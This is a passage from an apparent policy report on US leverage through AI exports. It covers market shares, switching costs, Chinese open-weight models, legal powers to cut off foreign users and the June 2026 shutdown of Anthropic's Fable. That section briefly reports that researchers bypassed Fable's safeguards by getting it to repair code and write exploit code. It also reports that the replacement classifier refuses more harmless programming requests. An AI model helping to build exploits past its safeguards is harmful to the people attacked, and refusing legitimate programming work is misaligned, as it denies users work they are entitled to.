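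In the third quarter of 2026, companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of that, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Oracle 4%. With SpaceX, CoreWeave, Anthropic and Salesforce, the American total is at least 74%. Alibaba has 4%, and several other Chinese companies have around 1% each. These figures cover all rented computing, including websites and databases as well as AI.

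For models, market share depends on whether one counts revenue or use. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, which would give the two American firms about 91% of the combined revenue of all eight. But on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to figures that the asset manager Evli takes from Bloomberg. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare providers, and its data doesn't include customers such as a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI. The 48% therefore can't be taken as a worldwide share, although the direction of change is clear.

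Downloads favour China even more. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, with more than 100,000 adapted versions. Some of those versions probably have many users and others none, so the number measures developers' interest better than daily use.

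| What is counted | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sales | about 85% (Nvidia alone) | not given | Fortune |
| AI computing power, by chip designer | over 60% for Nvidia, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest | small (Huawei) | Stanford HAI |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | at least 74% | at least 4% | Haranas |
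| AI revenue of eight leading developers | about 91% | about 9% | Epoch AI |
| Use on OpenRouter, June 2026 | at most 52% | 48% | Evli |
| Adapted open-weight models | not given | largest family (Qwen) | Luong |

Prices explain much of the gap between revenue and use. Suppose customers divide their work equally between an American model and a Chinese one that costs a tenth as much. The Chinese developer then has 50% of the use but only about 9% of the revenue. If the customers download the Chinese model and run it themselves, its developer still has half the use but no revenue.

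Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Axios called this aspirational, because nobody can see how much work downloaded models do. On OpenRouter, at least, the American share of tokens is much smaller than the American share of revenue. Revenue is probably the better guide to dependence. A firm that pays ten times as much for an American model presumably thinks the cheaper one couldn't do the job, so losing the American model would hurt. Token counts are a better measure of which models people are used to, which matters to officials who care about the values and technical standards a model carries.

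Advocates can fairly answer that America is far ahead in everything that takes large amounts of capital, whichever figure one uses. But all the percentages in the table include what Americans sell to each other, and a cloud bill paid by a company in Ohio gives Washington no influence over France. Leverage depends on the American share of each foreign country's own use, which these totals don't show separately.

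### From chips to models

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has compared AI exports with 5G, the mobile phone technology that Huawei sold to much of the world in the 2010s. He says many countries bought from Huawei because the United States had failed to put together a package they could buy instead. Sacks has the same history in mind when he warns about Huawei chips and DeepSeek models.

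Hiscott objects that AI chips work differently from 5G equipment. A telephone company that installs Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, but an AI chip can run almost any model. After the sale, the American side has no say in what the customer runs and no assurance of further income from models or applications. She reports that of 103 models Chinese developers made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware.

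She also argues that chip exports may help Chinese models more than American ones. Many companies and governments prefer open-weight models for their privacy and flexibility, and most of the best ones are Chinese. A ministry that buys a thousand Nvidia chips to run its own model is therefore likely to use Qwen. Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order behind the American AI Exports Program, worried in November 2025 that America might help pay for data centres abroad "only to find that the infrastructure is being used to run models from China".

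Ball's answer was to sell the layers together. An American AI developer would build the facility with chip and data-centre companies, then run its own service there. OpenAI already offers governments something like this, called "OpenAI for Countries". This is the advocates' best reply, and it would work as long as the American company operates the facility. But when Hiscott wrote in December 2025, most of the deals companies had announced were plain hardware sales, often with no public conditions.

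Leicht, who favours exports, would relax parts of the package. He thinks a deal that dictates applications will suit many governments badly because they don't yet know what they want AI for. If the underlying technology is American, whatever they add later will probably connect to American products anyway. He would even consider letting buyers run open-weight models on the hardware, provided American ones are good enough that buyers would choose them.

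A buyer who runs Qwen on Nvidia chips still depends on America for the chips. Hiscott's objection therefore mainly weakens the hope that hardware sales will spread American models, along with their values and subscription income. It weakens the claim that hardware sales create leverage much less, because a government planning to expand its data centre will want the next shipment of chips whatever model it runs.

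The America First Policy Institute compares AI to mobile phones around 2000, when the European standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA. The institute says CDMA was technically better, but GSM attracted more companies and had over 90% of the market by 2014. The example supports the institute's argument that a large following can beat a better product, but it is weaker evidence that market share gives a government leverage. Companies from many countries, including China's Huawei, made GSM equipment, and European governments had no practical way to withhold the standard from anyone. The US government would have the same problem with two of the American standards the institute hopes to spread, the programming library PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to other software. Both are free for anyone to use, including Chinese developers.

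### The cost of leaving

CUDA, Nvidia's own system for programming its chips, is the usual example of a technology that customers can't easily leave. It comes with large libraries of ready-made code for AI calculations. Engineers have spent well over a decade writing and tuning programs for it, so a company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite the code that matters most for speed, find new bugs and retrain its staff. The America First Policy Institute calls CUDA a moat and notes that PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, was built on top of it.

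Evidence of how hard it is to leave Nvidia's CUDA software tends to be indirect. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts the chips that researchers name in their papers and finds that Nvidia's still dominate. Papers naming AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and those naming Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, both from a very low base. These counts can't isolate the effect of the software, because researchers may also use Nvidia's chips because they are good and their universities already own them. Hiscott reports that the less mature software for Chinese chips makes training on them significantly slower and more expensive, but doesn't give a figure. Public measurements of the cost of moving a large system off CUDA are hard to find.

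Google's experience suggests that a rich and skilled company can do without CUDA. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs, which don't run CUDA. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. PyTorch also works with TPUs and AMD's chips, so developers who use it can avoid much of the work of rewriting code for those chips.

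But a customer who moves from Nvidia to Google's TPUs still depends on an American company, so TPUs are a greater risk to Nvidia's business than to American leverage. The switching cost that matters for foreign policy is the cost of leaving all American chip suppliers at once, which is much higher than the cost of leaving CUDA.

Cloud customers face different obstacles to switching providers. They may have signed contracts for several years, and they have to copy their data to the new provider while keeping their operations running. Programs written around one company's databases, passwords and security settings have to be changed to work elsewhere. Switching gets harder as a customer adds services. The case for selling early is strongest here, because a ministry that signed up five years ago has much more to move than one that signed up last month.

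Changes in market share are a poor measure of how often customers leave. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell from 29% to 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the market grew by 55%, so Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $31 billion to about $44 billion. Amazon may have lost hardly any customers, while a larger part of the new spending went to Google and others.

Models reached through an interface are much easier to replace. The customer's program sends text and gets text back, and in the simplest case an engineer only changes the address the text goes to. Checking that the new model does the job as well, and rewriting instructions that suited the old one, take longer. The best figures come from DoorDash, the food delivery company, which told congressional investigators how long it would need to give up its Chinese models. One model, which is part of a larger system,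 would take six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash could stop using most of the others almost immediately. These are the company's own estimates for downloaded models, but a rented American model should be no harder to replace.

Large customers also divide their work among several models. DoorDash's code review tool sends easy tasks to Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and difficult ones to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash found that this pair performed better and cost less than the two Anthropic models it had used before. Airbnb uses 13 models, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A firm that already uses several suppliers has done most of the work needed to switch between them. In terms of the CES model, AI models have a high elasticity of substitution, while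 chips have a low one for now.

Advocates reply that developers form habits around a model, as they do around a cloud service. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI agents, uses OpenAI's interface by default, and the America First Policy Institute expects thousands of such small defaults to keep developers loyal. Defaults have an effect, but developers can change them, and DeepSeek designed its interface to accept requests written for OpenAI's. Switching may become harder as agents take over longer tasks and keep records of how a firm works. The six-month switching time for one deeply embedded model at DoorDash could be an early sign.

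### Chinese models and Chinese chips

China can already supply models, and American companies are among the customers. On 20 November 2026, two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and concluded that firms choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American developer offered an open-weight model with the same combination of price and performance.

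Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, IANS reports. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot base model, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised the base. Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid the Chinese developers.

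The chairmen chose these three companies because they used Chinese models, so the examples don't show how common the practice is. Other reports suggest that it is spreading. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that Siemens was experimenting with Chinese AI for its daily operations, and that the startup Lindy had reportedly replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of what the best models cost.

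The evidence is thinner outside the United States. Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, put models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on its phones in 2025. The America First Policy Institute concludes that over 40% of African smartphone users now have Chinese AI as their default. The institute seems to count every owner of a Transsion phone as a user of its assistant, but many of them may own older phones or use ChatGPT instead.

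The chairmen fear that this will make America dependent on China, and their reasoning closely resembles the American case for exports. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who have described China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say Chinese developers lose a lot of money and survive on state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The chairmen cite Huawei and ZTE as a precedent. Rural American telephone companies bought the two firms' equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

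*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. The evidence from DoorDash doesn't support a cost that large, at least for one well-organised company. The chairmen have a better point about tracing, because a model that someone has adapted, renamed and put into another product is harder to find than a radio on a mast.

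Beijing would also find it hard to use this kind of dependence as leverage. It can withhold the next version of Qwen, but Airbnb could keep using the copies it already has to answer guests. The chairmen's other worries, such as hidden flaws or bias in the models, apply even if China never threatens to cut anyone off. An open-weight model does more to limit American firms' leverage than to give China its own, because customers who can run a free substitute have less to lose if OpenAI or Anthropic cuts them off. The substitute only needs to be good enough for the customer's work, even if the best American model is better.

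Sacks was right about DeepSeek's models spreading but early about Huawei's chips. Hiscott puts Huawei's 2025 production at about 805,000 Ascend chips, well short of what China wanted. Huawei was not yet exporting them at the end of that year, and its own plans included nothing to match Nvidia's H200 before late 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

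CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, from another Washington think tank, gives more weight to Huawei's other strengths. Huawei already runs telephone networks in many developing countries and knows the ministries there. It can offer a government the building, cooling, cloud service, chips, software and training in one affordable contract, and a weaker chip may be good enough as part of that package. CSIS says Huawei is building such relationships in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East, but doesn't say how many chips the company has shipped.

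A small country doesn't need many chips. One per cent of Huawei's 2025 production would be about 8,000 chips, a negligible share of the world market, but that could equip a modest national data centre. China might supply a few governments it particularly wants to win over, even while its own companies don't have enough. American leverage over chips is therefore likely to be stronger with countries that want hundreds of thousands of them than with those that want a few thousand.

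Advocates reply that China's weakness in chips is the reason to hurry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) describes "a closing window", and Leicht wants the world to have bought American before Chinese factories catch up. How urgent this is depends on when they do. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Washington has until 2028 at least and can be selective about buyers and terms. If Huawei catches up sooner, early sales are more valuable, but customers will also have an alternative sooner. For models, the window has already closed, so the United States would have to win customers back with something cheaper or better.

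### Company profits and government aims

Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer runs Claude or Qwen on it. Amazon earns money from servers that host DeepSeek. DoorDash saves money by using Kimi. These are sensible business choices for American companies, and each helps Chinese models spread. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI* predicts that commercial incentives will shape how AI spreads across markets, because private companies are leading its development.

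The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants the government to promote exports, concedes that firms may prefer "lucrative partners rather than strategic ones" and expects them to favour quick chip sales over projects that tie the customer in for longer. A poor country whose vote or harbour matters to Washington may be a bad customer for Nvidia. The foundation's remedy is public money and diplomacy, directed at treaty allies and at important undecided countries in the developing world. This is reasonable, but it makes total market share the wrong target, since a government could do better with smaller sales to strategically important countries.

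Chips are also scarce. Hiscott points out that American AI companies compete with foreign buyers for them, so a larger share abroad can leave American developers with less computing power for their own models. Foreign owners with no good use for their chips may rent them out, and the largest customers are likely to be Chinese. When she wrote, companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba were already renting many American chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts this practice. She would rather foreigners rented time on chips in the United States or closely allied countries. That would bring in income year after year and leave Washington with more to withhold than it has after a sale.

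Advocates also argue that foreign sales help fund the research that keeps America ahead, a benefit that doesn't depend on influence. The America First Policy Institute supports this with figures for semiconductors in general. American companies have 50.4% of the world market, but the United States accounts for only 19.2% of demand, so they could not have grown so large by selling only at home.

AI chips are different at present, because the United States takes 78% of the new computing power. Demand also still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, so a chip that Nvidia sells to Riyadh is often one it could have sold in Texas, and the sale adds little income for research. Foreign orders would matter much more if American companies cut their spending, since they could keep the research going, and that is a good reason to have customers abroad before they are needed. The administration has weakened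 its own argument by taking a share of the proceeds from chip sales to China, money that Axios notes the companies could otherwise have used to grow. Krishnan's claim that those sales hold back Huawei by taking its customers belongs to the separate dispute about China.

Leicht finds that governments in South Korea, Germany and France want "sovereignty", by which they mean chips they own and control without an American operator. He considers this partly an illusion, because chips need replacing every few years and the owners will still want American models. But he warns Washington against forcing buyers to stay with American products. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates barred the buyer from switching to Chinese products, and a similar clause might deter an ally from buying at all. Leicht suggests letting customers use the hardware as they like after a couple of years, when it is no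 longer the best available. That would make the package easier to sell, but customers could also switch to other suppliers more easily.

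## How the United States can cut off a foreign user

A supplier can end a service much faster than it can disable a machine somebody else owns, so the US government has more immediate power over a ministry that rents AI from an American company than over one that bought its own chips. Export control law covers goods, software and technology, while sanctions law also covers services. The Treasury can therefore forbid American companies to provide email or cloud storage to a person or organisation on its list.

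| Layer | What Washington can withhold | Main legal power | When the user feels it | Who bears the cost in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips, parts and support | Export licences | Months or years | Chip designers, unless another customer takes the chips |
| Foreign-owned data centres | Chips, if the owner serves barred customers | Export licences | Months | Chip designers |
| American-run cloud services and applications | The whole service | Sanctions | Hours or days | The company providing the service |
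| Models on the developer's servers | Access | Export licences (disputed) or sanctions | Hours | The developer and its other customers |
| Open-weight models | At most, future versions | Very little | Never, for copies already downloaded | The developer |

### Chips and the data centres that hold them

Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a data centre that loses its supplier at first loses only the ability to expand. If it starts level with competitors that double their computing power every year, it will have half their capacity after one year and a quarter after two. That would ruin a plan to train leading models, but a government that uses a few thousand chips to translate documents might not notice for years.

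Support can stop sooner. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for five countries covers chips and related software and technology, Morrison Foerster notes. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory company YMTC within days of new controls, the Wall Street Journal reported. A data centre would keep running longer than a chip factory, because servers need far less maintenance than chipmaking machines.

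BIS can stop a company's shipments by sending it an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and BIS has used such letters to block chip sales to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). When the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion because it had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers. Withholding an ordinary Blackwell chip from a buyer in Malaysia costs Nvidia much less while chips are scarce.

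Washington can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to named organisations. As of July 2026, the department had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count reported by S&P Global (2026).

A foreign company that owns American chips and rents them out is harder to control, because no American firm runs the service and could end it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. An operator anywhere in the world needs a licence if it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), operators that already have such customers get 90 days, until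 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

Enforcing this against a foreign owner whose chips are already installed is harder than refusing a shipment, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens the host countries. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licences for more of its chip purchases or lower its standing in the export control system.

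The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. So an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Over time, that should put more of the region's computing power in the hands of companies that Washington can directly order to stop serving a customer.

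### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale, and provided Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence.

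On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

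The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody, including Americans, could use Fable. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by closing both models to everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

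The stated reason was the jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks described the danger as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and repair it, and had found a few minor flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tried the same task on eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it.

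Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, but its comparison is specific, and outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The government has published no technical evidence of its own. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another report that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

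The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners", including their foreign staff, from the restrictions on Mythos. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day.

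By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

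None of this involved sorting users by nationality. When Fable returned, foreigners got it back on the same terms as Americans. Officials seem to have used the ban on foreigners to take the model off the market with the legal power they had available.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law normally deals with things that change hands, such as a crate of chips or a file of source code. Someone who types a question to Fable gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the customer received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which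 suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

Lutnick's order relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models this good at hacking could create such a risk, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used that risk to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner.

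Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible defence that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a user who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

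A narrower defence is that some of the answers, such as instructions that help someone build a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and whether they failed was in dispute.

The order also bypassed the usual review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether the Commerce Department had skipped an interagency process and public notice that the statute requires for controls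 on emerging technologies. Most of the lawyers who have written about the order think its legal basis is weak, but that made no practical difference over 18 days.

### What the June order proves about leverage

The order showed that the US government can make an American developer withdraw a leading model worldwide within an evening, without a court's approval and against the developer's wishes. Before June 2026 this risk was theoretical. Any foreign government that buys American AI now has reason to think a cut-off is more likely.

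The shutdown proves much less about influence over other governments. European politicians took it as a warning about their own dependence, but Washington had made no demand for their governments to accept or refuse. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls the shutdown a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak and argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies. The sequence of events supports that reading, since officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, which would have been an odd way to pressure Europe.

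The loss to customers was also small. Fable had been on sale for three days, and anyone who had started using it could go back to Opus 4.8 or buy from OpenAI. The June order therefore does not show how much a long cut-off from all American models would hurt.

Customers in Canada and Japan that had never defied Washington lost access along with everyone else. In the bargaining inequality, this raised both p, the chance of a cut-off after a refusal, and q, the chance of a cut-off despite good behaviour. If both rise by ten percentage points, the value of a concession, (p − q) × L, doesn't change, but buyers have more reason to look for another supplier.

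Only Anthropic made concessions. It had refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked. After 18 days without its best products, it promised the government early access to future models, along with computing power and staff to help test them. This was a successful use of economic pressure by the usual definitions, but the target was an American company.

### Two customers who lost Microsoft services

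In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Under the sanctions, anyone who gave Khan financial, material or technological support risked fines or prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

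Microsoft denies that it ever stopped or suspended services to the court itself, and says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". That wording leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. Either way, the sanctions worked without any order addressed to Microsoft, because anyone who kept serving Khan risked penalties.

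Unlike the June order, this cut-off had a political aim, which was to get the court to drop its cases against Israelis. The court had not withdrawn the warrant by the end of 2025, though losing one email account was a minor part of the sanctions, which also affected bank accounts and travel.

In the second case, the European Union imposed sanctions on 18 July 2025 on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns 49%. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and its Teams messaging service. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, and the lawsuit ended without a ruling.

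Microsoft, an American company with a large European business, suspended Nayara's email for eight days because it was wary of European law. Customers of American suppliers may therefore be exposed to other governments too, and Washington doesn't fully control when American companies cut someone off. India also had bargaining power. It is a large market for Microsoft, its courts can give orders to the company's Indian subsidiary, and a long suspension of one refiner could have alarmed Microsoft's other Indian customers.

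Both cases involved office software, which is easier to replace than a leading AI model. Khan and Nayara each found a new email provider quickly, although moving years of stored messages and documents takes longer.

### Hitting only the intended customer

Microsoft could apply the sanctions on Khan to him alone because it knew which account was his. The June order failed to separate foreigners from Americans because Anthropic's records don't include nationality. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a customer opens an account with an email address and a registration form that has no question about nationality. Software that guesses a user's location from the internet connection is easy to fool, and it can't show that an engineer working in San Francisco is foreign.

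An order against one country would be easier to carry out than the ban on all foreign nationals. Anthropic already prohibits use of its products from within China, and a developer could close the accounts of a named ministry or company in minutes. Some users would get round a national ban by disguising their location or asking a friend abroad to forward the answers. This evasion matters less for leverage than for keeping a dangerous capability from an enemy, because a government can't run its tax office through borrowed accounts.

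Foreign users are harder to cut off when the model is inside another product. Many programs send requests to a model without the user knowing which one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the two models, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could use them. A foreign bank that had been cut off might still use the model through software it buys from a local supplier. Closing the supplier's account would also cut off all its other customers.

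The ban also applied to people Washington needed. Until the exemption of 26 June, it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model whose safeguards the company was trying to repair. Rozenshtein had warned of this problem three days after the order. He thought a lasting rule of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

### Damage to American companies

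Anthropic was preparing to go public when the order came, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote on the first night that investors might doubt whether the company could remain a leading AI developer if the government kept singling out its models. When the models returned, Bove described another shutdown as a continuing risk to the share sale.

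Other exporters worried about their own sales. The order came less than three weeks before applications closed for the American AI Exports Program. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, thought the episode might be a one-off, but expected suppliers to plan for suddenly losing a layer of the AI stack.

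The department still named 33 consortia in November, so the order didn't scare American suppliers away from the programme. It is harder to tell whether it scared buyers, because a ministry can choose another supplier without announcing it. How much a cut-off hurts the United States also depends on how other customers see it. When a sanctioned individual loses an account, other customers can assume they are safe, but they couldn't assume that after the June order.

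### When companies resist

Anthropic refused a request and obeyed an order on the same day. Most American companies would probably do the same, since breaking export law can bring criminal penalties. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise has some value, but a company usually has to comply while it sues.

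Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government over the June order on 23 June, The Star reported in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether using a model is an export. Anthropic itself challenged a separate measure, the Pentagon's decision in March to label it a supply-chain risk. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, NPR reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling came almost six months after the label, and a cut-off can have most of its effect in much less time.

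Commercial resistance may last longer. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to demand notice of any government order, lower fees during a suspension and proof that the supplier can switch them to another model. Each clause reduces the loss a customer would suffer in a cut-off, which slightly weakens the threat of one.

The government provokes less resistance when it limits who gets a new model first. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let officials examine a model for up to 30 days before release and agree with them on who gets it first. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take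 part. Holding back a model that nobody has bought yet breaks no contracts and interrupts nobody's work, and it lets officials choose which customers, and potentially which countries, get the model early.

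## What the United States has asked for in return for access

The June 2026 order against Anthropic came with no demand on any foreign government, so it isn't evidence of whether withholding AI wins political concessions. In several other cases since 2023, American officials did say what they wanted in return for access. Under a test like Pape's for sanctions, such a case counts as a success for leverage only if the other side made a substantial concession that access to AI explains better than tariffs, weapons or money do. That is hard to establish because Washington usually bargains with several of these at once.

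### G42 and its Chinese equipment

The clearest concession came from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and held stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, while American officials pressed G42 about its Chinese ties. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 G42 said it had given up its Chinese shares too. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, under a security agreement that the American and UAE governments helped shape.

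This fits the theory well. The United States made a specific demand, G42 met it, and in return G42 got chips and a partner that no Chinese company could match. But the concession may have been smaller than it looked, because some of the money may have stayed in Chinese companies. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund that managed G42's Chinese stakes.

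A few years earlier, the UAE had walked away from a larger deal. The United States had agreed to sell it F-35 fighter jets, but American officials were worried about Huawei's role in the country's telephone networks. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, objecting to the cost and to limits on how it could use the aircraft. Chips may have mattered more to Abu Dhabi than jets, and replacing one company's servers is also much cheaper than replacing a national telephone network.

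The Biden administration needed months to help broker the Microsoft deal and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated as they waited for licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

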